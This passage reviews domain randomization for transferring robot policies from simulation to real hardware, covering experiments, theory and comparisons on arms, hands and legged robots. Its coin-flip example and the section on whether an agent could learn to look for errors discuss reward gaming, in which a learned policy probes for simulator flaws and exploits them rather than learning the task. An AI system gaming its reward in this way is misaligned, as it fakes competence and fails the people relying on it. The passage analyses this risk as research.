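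The researchers did little to match the simulator to the robot. When they sent the same commands to the real and simulated arms, the joints moved in visibly different ways. Even so, a policy trained across all the randomised simulators succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts on the real arm, close to its 91% in simulation.

That policy had a memory, so the fairest test of randomization compares two policies without one. The policy trained with random physics succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts on the real robot, and the policy trained with fixed physics failed in all 10. Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy with memory, removing one source of variation at a time. Success on the robot fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise.

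These figures show that training with varied physics can beat training with a single set of wrong physics, but not that it beats training with accurate physics, because the fixed simulator was poorly calibrated too. Peng and colleagues expected that more calibration would have improved their results.

### A robot hand with its randomizations removed

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at the AI company OpenAI came closer to making that comparison in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. They trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. The hand got a new target each time it succeeded, and the run ended when it dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 targets.

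They measured the real hand and adjusted the simulated one to match, then centred many of the random ranges on the measured values. Friction varied by 30% either way, masses by 50% and the block's dimensions by 5%. They also added rough models of effects that the basic simulator lacked, such as slack in the tendons, delayed actions and tracking markers that briefly disappeared. They applied small random forces to the block to represent other effects they had not modelled. The policy received no input from the hand's touch sensors, because their readings depended on things like temperature and air pressure that would have been hard to simulate.

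To find out which additions mattered, the researchers trained five policies and ran each one ten times on the real hand, alternating between policies in case the hand changed during testing. The table gives the number of consecutive targets reached.

| Training simulator | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| No sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 |
| No random physics | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
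| No added effects | 3.5 | 2 | 16 |
| None of these | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

The policy in the last row appears to have trained in the calibrated simulator without any variation, which makes it the closest thing here to an accurate baseline. But its simulator also lacked the real hand's slack and delays. Adding them makes a simulator more accurate as well as more varied, so the difference between 0 and 13 doesn't measure the effect of variety alone. The policy trained without random physics is a better comparison because its simulator kept the slack and delays, and its median was still only 2. Each row has only one policy, but this one's best run scored 7, which is below the median of the fully randomized policy.

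The calibrated simulator still had errors that measurement couldn't fix. It turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and its rigid fingertips didn't deform against the block. The result therefore supports varying parameters around their measured values, rather than using those values alone, when the simulator's structure is wrong.

Randomisation increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100. On OpenAI's computers, this lengthened training from an hour and a half to 50 hours.

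### How a policy can work out which simulator it is in

A policy with memory can estimate masses and friction during an episode, as the robot vacuum cleaner could estimate its wheels' grip. A policy that receives only the current state can't, so it has to use behaviour that works tolerably for every puck.

Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory using an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. These numbers summarised earlier states and actions, and the policy used them with the current state and the goal to choose each action. The network learned to store whatever helped it earn reward, without being explicitly trained to estimate friction or mass. A second network, used only during training to evaluate the policy's progress, received the simulator's true parameters.

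An alternative is to train a separate network to estimate the parameters and pass the estimates to the policy. The engineer must then choose in advance which parameters to estimate. Peng and colleagues argued that this requires assumptions about the physics that may not hold on a real robot.

In the pushing task, the policy with an LSTM succeeded in 89% of real attempts, compared with 70% for a policy that was given its last eight states and actions and 67% for one with no history. Each policy had 12 to 28 attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference. The gap was wider on the robot hand, where the median was 13 targets with an LSTM and 3.5 or 3 without one, although the researchers ran these tests at different times.

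Andrychowicz and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the policy was identifying its simulator. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds in simulation, the LSTM's hidden state was enough to tell whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. Policies with and without memory learned the simulated task equally well and equally fast when nothing varied between episodes, so memory was useful because the simulators differed.

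Identification can also go wrong. The real hand sometimes dropped the block soon after starting, and the researchers suggested that the policy may have misjudged some property of its surroundings.

### Ranges that widen automatically

In all these experiments, engineers had to strike the same balance as Jakobi between ranges too narrow to cover the real robot and ranges too wide to learn from. OpenAI's next project let the training program set the ranges. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, called the method automatic domain randomization. For the policy, it works like this:

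1. Start with every parameter at the value measured on the robot, so that there is no variation.
2. Pick a parameter at random and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the others from their own ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many targets it reaches.
4. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

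The program alternates these tests with ordinary training on simulators drawn from the current ranges, which grow as the policy improves.

Akkaya and colleagues compared the method with hand-set ranges on the earlier block task. They tested each policy 500 times in simulation, using the hand-set ranges, and ten times on the real hand. They measured the breadth of the ranges by the average logarithm of their widths, so an increase of 0.1 means the ranges are typically about 10% wider.

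| Training ranges | Breadth | Days of training | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.348 at most | 13.8 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 13.8 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, very large | 0.305 | Not given | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
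| Automatic, largest | 0.393 | Not given | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

Policies trained with wider randomisation ranges performed better on the real hand, but they had also trained for longer, and the two with the widest ranges had used more computing power. The "large" policy, whose ranges were set automatically, can be compared directly with the policy whose ranges were set by hand, because both had the same training time and settings. They scored about the same in simulation, but on the real hand the "large" policy averaged five times as many targets. Its ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide, and they had also grown gradually. In a separate simulated test, policies that started with wide, fixed ranges learned much more slowly than one whose ranges grew.

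Akkaya and colleagues used the same approach to teach the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An existing program computed the sequence of moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The simulated cube had 26 pieces and 66 joints. The researchers bevelled the edges of the pieces because perfectly square ones made the cube too hard to turn. They matched its other properties to a real cube only roughly, as a starting point for randomisation. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice.

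The researchers modelled the hand more carefully, adding tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and fitting the joint movements to recordings from the real ones. They report that this improved performance significantly. So the project that relied most on widening the randomisation ranges also made its simulator more accurate.

The researchers did not compare the cube-solving policy with one trained in an accurate simulator without variation. They did compare training with and without randomization for the network that located the cube in camera images. Without randomization, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones. With randomization, the average errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

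### Whether reality becomes one more variation

Tobin and colleagues proposed that, with enough variety in the simulator, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". If the real world were a typical variation, a policy should do about as well there as in simulation. The pushing policy nearly did, succeeding 89% of the time in reality and 91% in simulation. But the network that located objects on a table was off by 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation and about 1.5 in reality. The robot hand of 2018 reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 in reality, and even the best policy of 2019 dropped from a mean of 46.7 in simulation to 32.0 in reality. In these cases the real world may still have been within the training ranges, but it was harder than a typical training simulator.

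Strictly, reality is another variation of the simulator only if some combination of parameter values reproduces it. That may be nearly true when the unknown is the mass of a puck. But the 2018 hand simulator could not have reproduced the real hand at any setting of friction or mass, because it had no tendons or soft fingertips. The policy worked anyway, so transfer cannot always require a simulator that can reproduce reality. It may be enough for behaviour that works in all the simulators to work on the robot too. For example, pushing or shaking the simulated block at random could teach the policy a firm grip, which would help against many disturbances that nobody modelled.

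Even this weaker condition requires the ranges to cover the differences that matter, and several failures occurred where they didn't. Sadeghi and Levine's drone, which had seen no reflective doors in training, crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind it. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a ball instead of a block and got only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they hadn't varied any of the parameters that govern rolling. The block sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulated hand lacked. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues retested the 2018 policy after changing the hand's hardware, and the median number of targets it reached fell from 13 to 2.

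Which differences matter also depends on the task. Tobin and colleagues gained only a little accuracy by varying the camera's position. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, where robot arms had to act on what their cameras showed, varying camera position and table height helped more than varying backgrounds, lighting or clutter.

Engineers often find the ranges they need by testing policies on the robot. The 2018 hand policies never trained on real data, but Akkaya and colleagues say the project required a great deal of manual tuning, with repeated tests on the real hand guiding the choice of ranges. When they reused those ranges for the altered hand without retuning, the newly trained policy reached a median of one target. Some of the 2018 success therefore came from information about the real robot, which entered through the ranges instead of the training data.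 *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes a family of later methods that use such information openly, adjusting the distribution of simulators with real-world data during training.

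## What theory says about averaging over many wrong simulators

Domain randomization trains a policy to do well on average across simulators that an engineer draws at random. A high average can overstate how well the policy will do in reality, either because the policy was lucky in the simulators it trained in or because every simulator differs from reality in the same way. Drawing more simulators reduces the first problem but not the second.

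### Why the best policy in training looks better than it is

Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, studied the effect of luck in which simulators are drawn for training. Suppose training draws n simulators. Let Ĵₙ(π) be the average return of a policy π on those n simulators, and J(π) its average return over every simulator the engineer could have drawn. Training finds πₙ, the policy with the highest Ĵₙ, while π* is the policy with the highest J.

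1. For a policy fixed before the draw, good and bad luck cancel out on average, so E[Ĵₙ(π)] = J(π). This is true of π*.
2. πₙ has the highest score on the sample, so it scores at least as well there as π* does. Averaged over many draws, E[Ĵₙ(πₙ)] ≥ J(π*).
3. No policy has a higher J than π*, so J(π*) ≥ J(πₙ).

Together these give

E[Ĵₙ(πₙ)] ≥ J(π*) ≥ E[J(πₙ)].

On average, then, the winner scores at least as high in training as it does over all the simulators, and the gap, which is usually positive, is called the optimisation bias.

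A similar argument covers what happens as n rises. Say a policy scores a, b and c in three simulators. Its average, (a + b + c)/3, is also the average of its scores on the three possible pairs, (a + b)/2, (a + c)/2 and (b + c)/2. If you could pick a different policy for each pair, the average of the best scores would be at least as high as with one policy for all three. Each pair is itself a random sample of two simulators, so the expected best score on three simulators can't exceed the expected best score on two. The same steps work for any n:

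E[Ĵₙ₊₁(πₙ₊₁)] ≤ E[Ĵₙ(πₙ)].

J(π*) doesn't depend on n, so the expected amount by which the winning score exceeds J(π*) never grows as n increases. The proof doesn't show how fast this excess shrinks, or that it reaches zero.

Muratore and colleagues built a training method, SPOTA, that uses this idea to decide when to stop. It estimates how much return a policy gives up compared with the best possible one, J(π*) − J(π), as follows:

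1. Train a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. Draw several new sets. For each set, start from the candidate and train it further to get a reference policy.
3. Compare the candidate with each reference policy in the simulators where that reference trained. If the reference does worse, count the difference as zero.
4. Compute an upper confidence limit for the average difference. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise repeat with more simulators.

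The paper states that the underlying estimate can't be lower than the true loss, but its derivation supports this only on average. The estimate can be zero for a poor candidate policy if a new set of simulators happens to suit it.

### A hundred policies that flip coins

In a made-up example, one reliable policy scores 0.8 in every simulator. Each of 100 worthless policies scores 1 or 0 in each simulator, decided by a separate fair coin flip. Training picks the policy with the highest average score, and the reliable policy wins ties.

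With one simulator, about half of the worthless policies pass and beat the honest one. With ten, a worthless policy has to pass at least nine, and the probability of that is 11/1,024, or about 1.07%. The chance that at least one of the hundred worthless policies does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0107)¹⁰⁰, or about 66%. With 100 simulators, a worthless policy has to pass at least 81, and the chance that any of them does is about 1 in 70 million.

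| Simulators | Chance that a worthless policy wins | Winner's average score in training | Winner's average score in new simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 66% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A neural network can represent far more than a hundred policies, so it is more likely that one will do well by luck. But adding simulators quickly makes this less likely. Even with a million worthless policies, the chance that one of them wins on 100 simulators is only about 1 in 7,000. Training that redraws the simulator for every episode, as most of the robot experiments did, uses many thousands of simulators, so this kind of luck is unlikely to be its main problem.

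### An error that more simulators cannot remove

Now suppose that all the simulators share an error, and that one of the worthless policies exploits it. This policy scores 1.0 in every simulator but fails on the real robot. With one simulator, about 50 other worthless policies also score 1.0 by luck, so training may pick any of them. With 100 simulators, the lucky policies no longer average 1.0, and training picks the exploit almost every time. Adding simulators makes this outcome more likely, and no number of them leads training to pick the policy that works on the real robot.

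The optimisation bias doesn't reveal the problem either. The exploit would score 1.0 in any number of new simulators too, so its training score is an accurate estimate of its average over simulators. The difference between a policy's training score and its score in reality has two parts:

Ĵₙ(πₙ) − J_real(πₙ) = [Ĵₙ(πₙ) − J(πₙ)] + [J(πₙ) − J_real(πₙ)].

The first bracket is error due to chance, which shrinks as the number of simulators, n, grows. The second is the difference between the whole family of simulators and the real world, which can stay large however big n is. Tests such as SPOTA's measure only how well a policy carries over to other simulators from the same family.

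Muratore and colleagues ran into this limit when they changed physics engines. They trained policies in the Vortex engine to balance a ball on a plate held by a simulated robot arm, then tested them in the Bullet engine. The randomized policies lost less performance than one trained in a single simulator. But the researchers noted that their guarantee no longer applied, because the two engines handle some parameters, such as friction, differently.

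But a shared error doesn't always do harm. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. In one experiment, its torso had a mass of 6 in every training simulator, while friction, joint damping and inertia varied. The policy still worked across a broad range of other masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. The fixed mass was a shared error, but a way of hopping that tolerates varied friction and damping probably also tolerates some change in mass. In the coin-flip example, by contrast, the winning behaviour works only because of the error, and nothing that varies makes it fail.

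### When the real world is one of the simulators

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked how well a randomized policy must do if the simulators share no error. They model each simulator as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the states that may follow. The M simulators differ only in those probabilities. At the start of each episode, the program picks one simulator uniformly at random, without identifying it to the agent.

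Chen and colleagues measure success by the gap

Gap(π) = V*_real − V^π_real,

where V^π_real is the total reward that policy π earns on the real robot in one episode, and V*_real is what the best policy for that robot would earn. (This is different from the reality gap, which compares one policy's performance in simulation and in reality.) Their main result relies on these assumptions:

- One of the M simulators matches the real world exactly.
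- Training finds the policy with the highest possible average across the simulators.
- The policy can remember everything that has happened in the episode.
- In every simulator, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

The last assumption rules out mistakes that the agent can't undo, such as dropping the block in OpenAI's robot-hand task, which ended the run. Chen and colleagues give an example without this assumption in which the policy can lose a fixed share of the available reward, however long the episode lasts.

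Under these assumptions, in an episode of H steps, the gap is at most

constant × D × √(M³ × H × log(MH)).

The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the episode length H, so the average loss per step shrinks in longer episodes. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the bound grows only with powers of log H. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of simulators, no policy can guarantee a gap of smaller order than √(DMH).

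The proof compares the randomized policy with a simpler one. If the simulators all differ clearly, this comparison policy tries informative actions to identify its simulator, then acts as well as possible there. The main bound also covers simulators too alike to tell apart. For these, the comparison policy is an exploration algorithm that learns during the episode and limits its total loss without having to identify the simulator. Suppose the comparison policy loses at most C in every simulator. The randomized policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most C, and its losses over all M simulators add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most MC.

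Both kinds of comparison policy depend on memory. Suppose a robot has two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 at each press. In one simulator it is the left button, and in the other it is the right. A policy without memory presses the left button with some fixed probability, so it loses at least half the reward in at least one of the simulators. A policy with memory can try one button and switch if it gives no reward, so it misses at most one reward. Chen and colleagues show that memory and randomization are both needed to keep the worst possible gap from growing in proportion to H.

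The bound is too loose to predict how a particular robot will perform. If the unknown constant were 1, then with ten simulators and D = 10, the bound would fall below the maximum possible loss only in episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps. Doubling the number of simulators, M, also makes the bound about 2.8 times larger, because the simulator that matches reality then counts for a smaller share of the average.

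In practice, randomization usually draws parameter values from a continuous range, where the chance of hitting the exact real values is zero. Chen and colleagues extend the result to this case, assuming that simulators close to reality give the policy similar returns. The main term of the bound is then divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, which can be tiny when the ranges are wide. If the uniform ranges of ten parameters double in width, the chance that all ten values fall within a fixed distance of the real ones drops by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean worse performance, though, as OpenAI's robot hand did better when its ranges widened.

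Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, report that a tighter version of the bound is possible, but it still grows quickly with the number of simulators. They attribute this partly to ignoring data from the real system, and analyse a method that instead fits the distribution of simulator parameters to recordings from the robot. They prove that as the data grow, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameter values with no spread. The result is a single accurate simulator, so variety here only makes up for missing measurements.

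That result again requires some setting of the simulator to match the real system. A hand simulator without tendons or soft fingertips doesn't meet this condition, nor does a simulator in which the agent slides along every wall. The two theorems give no reason to expect training in simulators like these to work, though they don't show that it must fail.

### Training for the average or for the worst case

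Instead of the average, training can maximise the return in the least favourable simulator. *Robust* Markov decision processes formalise this. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains, the engineer first defines an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every version of the world's behaviour that is plausible given the data. Training then looks for the policy that solves

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ).

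Worst-case training seeks the policy with the highest guaranteed return across a set of possible simulators, called the uncertainty set. The guarantee doesn't cover reality if reality lies outside that set, a limitation that averaging shares. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, though some restricted kinds of uncertainty set are manageable.

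EPOpt, the method Rajeswaran and colleagues used for their hopping robot, is a compromise that maximises the average return over the fraction ε of simulators where the policy does worst, known as conditional value at risk. In each round, they drew 240 simulators and ran the policy once in each. They updated the policy on all the runs for the first few rounds, because starting with only the worst made learning unstable, and then on only the worst 10%.

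Suppose a fast policy scores 1.0 in 90% of simulators and 0 in the rest, while a careful policy scores 0.7 in all of them. The fast policy has a higher average score, 0.9 against 0.7, but a lower worst-case score. EPOpt's objective, which averages over the worst fraction ε of cases, favors the careful policy if ε is below a third.

Worst-case training also protects better than averaging against errors that only some simulators contain. In the earlier example, an exploit scored 1.0 in simulators with an error and 0 in those without it, so its average beat an honest score of 0.8 once more than 80% of simulators contained the error. If training counts only the worst 10% of simulators, this threshold rises to 98%. If it counts only the single worst simulator, the exploit loses as long as one simulator lacks the error. But if every simulator has the error, the exploit wins under all three objectives.

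Experimental comparisons have given mixed results. With ε at 10%, the hopping robot coped with a wider range of masses and friction than one trained for average performance, and Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the extra caution caused almost no loss of performance. In Muratore and colleagues' ball-balancing task, however, EPOpt did better only in a limited set of conditions, such as very low rolling friction, and the methods trained for average performance beat it in most others. Both comparisons were entirely in simulation.

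Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, suggest that the better choice may depend partly on how much data is available about the real system. They study systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. With plenty of data, training for average performance across a suitable distribution of simulated systems approaches the best possible controller at the fastest achievable rate. Treating the best estimate of the system as exact does too. With little data, designing for the worst case does better because it can keep the system stable even when the estimates are rough.

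Averaging over simulators can also lead an agent to break a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must keep some quantity, such as the expected number of collisions, below a fixed limit. Whatever mix of simulators it trains on, the agent learns to take the more rewarding of two actions. That action exceeds the limit in the real world, even if every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. The paper attributes this partly to the averaging and partly to the mismatch between every simulator and the real world, so a very small error shared by all the simulators can have a large effect.

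### Why wide ranges can make a policy too cautious

Suppose a wheeled robot has to pick a speed without knowing how slippery the floor is, and must then stop within one metre. Its score is its speed if it stops in time and zero if it doesn't. If the friction coefficient is f, the highest safe speed is √(2 × f × 9.81) metres per second. On a real floor with f = 0.5, that is 3.1 metres per second. The best speeds in training, with friction drawn uniformly from a range around 0.5, are as follows.

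| Friction range in training | Best speed for the worst case | Best speed for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.8 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.4 m/s | 2.4 m/s |

Widening the range slows the robot under both objectives, although the real floor hasn't changed. Worst-case training halves the robot's speed to allow for ice-like floors that it may never meet. Training for the average reduces speed less, but the robot crashes in a quarter of the simulators. If the robot could test its brakes gently and remember the result, it could drive faster on floors with enough grip. Caution therefore sacrifices the most speed when a policy has no memory, or when a first mistake would do too much damage for the policy to learn by trying.

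*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* makes a similar point about a drone in wind. The wind doesn't respond to what the drone does, so planning as if it always blew in the worst way can be needlessly cautious. Several policies may also have the same worst-case performance but perform differently in ordinary conditions. The paper proposes choosing, from the policies with the best worst-case performance, one that no other policy can beat in some conditions without doing worse in others.

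Very wide ranges do seem to reduce precision in practice, but so do very narrow ones. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones, and 0.20 with ranges in between. Errors in sideways speed and turning barely changed.

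A policy trained for the average can also perform poorly in some of its training simulators. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a policy trained with randomized mass and friction for a simulated two-legged runner did poorly even on the combinations it was trained on. The researchers suggest that it had specialised in some combinations, sacrificing performance on others, and that the training problem was also hard to optimise. When they chose the random parameters better, randomization produced the most robust policy of all the methods they tried.

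*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot first, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. It also advises keeping realistic links between parameters, since impossible combinations can teach a policy to ignore things it should use. Measuring first keeps the ranges narrow where the engineer has good measurements, but it can't help with effects the engineer doesn't know about.

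### Could an agent learn to look for errors?

One of the proofs that support randomization also suggests how it could fail. When the simulators differ clearly, Chen and colleagues' comparison policy identifies which one it is in and then maximizes reward there. If that simulator has an error that yields extra reward, maximizing reward means exploiting the error. An agent with memory could therefore learn to test for errors at the start of each episode and exploit any it finds. Variation would stop it from relying on one particular error, but would not stop exploitation altogether.

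This objection is inferred from the theory, not from experiments. How much harm such a policy would do depends on what happens when it tests the real world. In the earlier example, a policy that tested for the error and behaved honestly when it found none beat the honest policy in training. If testing lowers the score by 0.02 and half the simulators contain the error, it still wins by 0.88 to 0.8. On a real robot it scores 0.78 if the test correctly finds no error. If the test wrongly finds one a quarter of the time, the score falls to 0.58.

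The outcome could be worse if every simulator contains some exploitable error, even if the errors differ. If there are ten possible errors and each simulator contains exactly one, no single error is common enough to rely on, but an agent could try all ten in turn and always find one that works. It would never need to do the task as intended, so it might never learn how, and it would then have no working strategy in a real world without any of the errors. One remedy would be to include many simulators in which none of the known exploits work, so that the agent has to learn the task itself.

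Chen and colleagues' theorem can't establish whether varied errors make agents more robust, because it assumes that one of the simulators matches reality exactly. Any trick that works in that simulator also works in the real world, so it isn't an exploit. The danger is that the agent will mistake the real world for a simulator that differs from it, and use a trick that works only in that simulator.

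Some experiments show parts of this process. OpenAI's robot-hand policy stored information about the block's size in its memory, which shows that a policy can learn to identify features of its simulator. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that agents trained with random changes of appearance earned very different returns across appearances. It interprets this as a sign that they had learned different policies for different appearances, although appearance was irrelevant to the task. Neither experiment tested whether the agents were looking for errors to exploit.

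A direct test would be to train a policy in simulators with planted errors and then run it in a simulator without them. If the policy spent its first steps trying the planted errors, and did worse than a policy trained without them, that would support the objection. Training a third policy with the same errors but no memory would show whether memory was the cause.

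## Robot tests that compare accurate, varied and simplified physics

An engineer who can't build a perfect simulator can still choose which of its faults to fix, which to vary and which to leave alone. Since 2018, several groups have tested these choices on real robots. Most changed either accuracy or breadth, the two properties in the two-by-two table, and held the other roughly constant. Breadth here means only variety in the physics, although some of the robots also trained in hundreds of different buildings.

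### Motors and delays on four-legged robots

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, to trot and gallop. They started with a simulator that used the Bullet physics engine, in which motors and sensors responded instantly. To improve it, they took a Minitaur apart, measured and weighed the pieces, and wrote a new motor model. The first version of this model made torque proportional to current, but a real motor's torque levels off at high currents. As a result, controllers that worked in simulation often couldn't lift the real robot's feet, so the researchers added this effect to the model. They also measured delays by sending the motors a brief pulse and timing the response. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the circuit board controlling the motors and usually 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer running the policy.

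They then compared three simulators for trotting: the original, the original with random pushes to the robot's body, and the improved one with the same pushes. For each simulator, they trained 100 policies, picked the three with the highest simulated returns, and ran each policy three times on the robot. All the chosen policies did well in simulation. On the robot, both groups from the original simulator did poorly, while the group from the improved simulator did about as well as in simulation. The policies also failed if the simulator lacked either the new motor model or the delay.

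This comparison favours accurate physics when the breadth of variation is equal. Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of variation by training policies with and without random pushes and random values for ten quantities, including mass, friction and delay. In simulated tests, the randomized policies had lower average returns, but their returns varied less between tests. On the robot, randomization narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance. The best results came from combining randomization with a policy that sensed only the body's tilt and rate of rotation. In all nine runs with this combination, the robot travelled more than three metres without falling.

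Variety therefore helped Minitaur once the motor model and delay were accurate. It is less clear whether variety could have replaced that accuracy, because the researchers added only random pushes to the original simulator. They didn't try random delays with the original motors, which would have been a closer test of varying the error that mattered.

The original simulator also prevented policies from learning to gallop. A policy trained there from scratch learned a slow walk, perhaps because the simulated motors were too heavily damped, and the real robot fell immediately when using it. In the improved simulator, most training runs produced a gallop, which reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the real robot.

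Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used ANYmal, a robot about the size of a medium dog. Its twelve motors, which each move a joint through a spring, were harder to model. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its recent speeds and from how far it had been from its target angles. They needed less than four minutes of recordings from the robot, which gave over a million samples. On movements produced by a trained policy, the network's average error was 0.97 newton metres, compared with 5.74 for an ideal motor model, which assumes that a motor can produce any torque instantly.

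Researchers trained walking policies with three motor models and otherwise identical procedures. With the ideal model, the real robot shook its legs violently and fell before completing a step. The same happened with a model built by hand, although it ran the motors' actual control software and had been tuned for more than a week. With the learned model, the robot walked for five minutes without failing. Its average forward speed was within 2.2% of the commanded speed, and another policy broke the robot's speed record by 25%.

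In all three simulators, the policies trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with masses up to 15% above or below the estimates and joints and centres of mass moved by up to 2 centimetres. This variety couldn't make up for an inaccurate motor model, because the motor errors were the same in every version. Hwangbo and colleagues didn't train a policy with the learned motor model and a single body, so their test doesn't show how much the 30 versions helped.

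The policies also kept working on the robot for more than three months, while the researchers changed about 2 kilograms of equipment and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. A policy trained in a closely fitted simulator can evidently tolerate some later changes to the robot.

### A robot that walked without random physics

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, asked whether a walking robot needs random physics at all. An earlier group had trained policies for the same robot, the four-legged Laikago, with random physics, and still had to adapt them on the real machine. Xie and colleagues trained without random physics, and their policies could trot and pace on the real Laikago straight away. (In a pace, both legs on one side swing together.)

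Their simulator belongs in the accurate, narrow cell of the table, at least for the quantities they checked. The manufacturer had measured the body's mass, typically to within 5%, and the robot's delay was usually under 4 milliseconds. The policies could tolerate much larger errors. In separate tests on the robot, a trotting policy stayed upright for ten seconds with an extra 10 kilograms on its back and with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Training still included some random variation, because the policy added random changes to its own actions as it explored.

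The researchers traced the earlier failure partly to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier policy did not, and its motors pulled less stiffly towards their target angles. When they removed the velocity estimate, the real robot often fell sideways. When they made the motors stiff, it sometimes kicked its feet backwards because a foot had not touched the ground at the expected time. Randomizing mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay did not fix either problem, and training with sideways pushes did not make up for the missing velocity estimate.

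Randomization also worsened performance on some measures. For pacing policies without the velocity estimate, it raised the longest delay they could tolerate in simulation from 12 to 38 milliseconds. But it reduced the strongest sideways push they could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons, and the largest extra load from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was one of the randomized quantities. With the standard design, randomization cut the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot.

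Varying only the delay gave a better result. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle a delay of 32 milliseconds, in simulation and in reality, compared with 17 for policies trained without delays. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing a quantity only when tests show that errors in it cause failures. They tested only one standard policy per gait for robustness on the robot, and they expected simulator errors to matter more for running and jumping.

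### Random forces instead of random parameters

In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared two ways of adding variety to the same partly calibrated simulator. They set up a simulated seven-joint arm so that its response to a test command matched recordings from the real arm. They made educated guesses about friction and other properties of the objects. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, or tilt a cardboard plate to slide an object to a target.

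In one condition, the simulator drew many of its parameters at random for each episode, 56 of them in the reaching task and 67 in the pushing task. In another, the parameters stayed fixed, but at every time step the program applied small random forces to the arm and any movable objects. In simplified form, the simulator computed

mass × acceleration = motor forces + contact forces + random force.

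The random force averaged zero, so the researchers only had to choose its range for each direction of movement, or 7 to 13 numbers depending on the task. Tuning these ranges took a few hours, while tuning the random parameters took several days. The table shows successes on the real arm for policies without memory.

| Variation in training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
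| Random parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 |

Policies trained with a calibrated arm but no variation succeeded every time in simulation and usually failed in reality. Those trained with random forces had the highest success rate in each task, but when Valassakis and colleagues compared returns, they found that no method was clearly best overall.

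In the pushing task, much of the disadvantage of training with random parameters already appeared in simulation. Under the same kind of variation as in training, the policy trained with random parameters succeeded only 55% of the time, while the one trained with random forces always succeeded. More training or better-chosen ranges might have reduced the difference. In the sliding task, the policy trained with random parameters never reached the target but never dropped the object, while the one trained with random forces dropped it in four of seven attempts.

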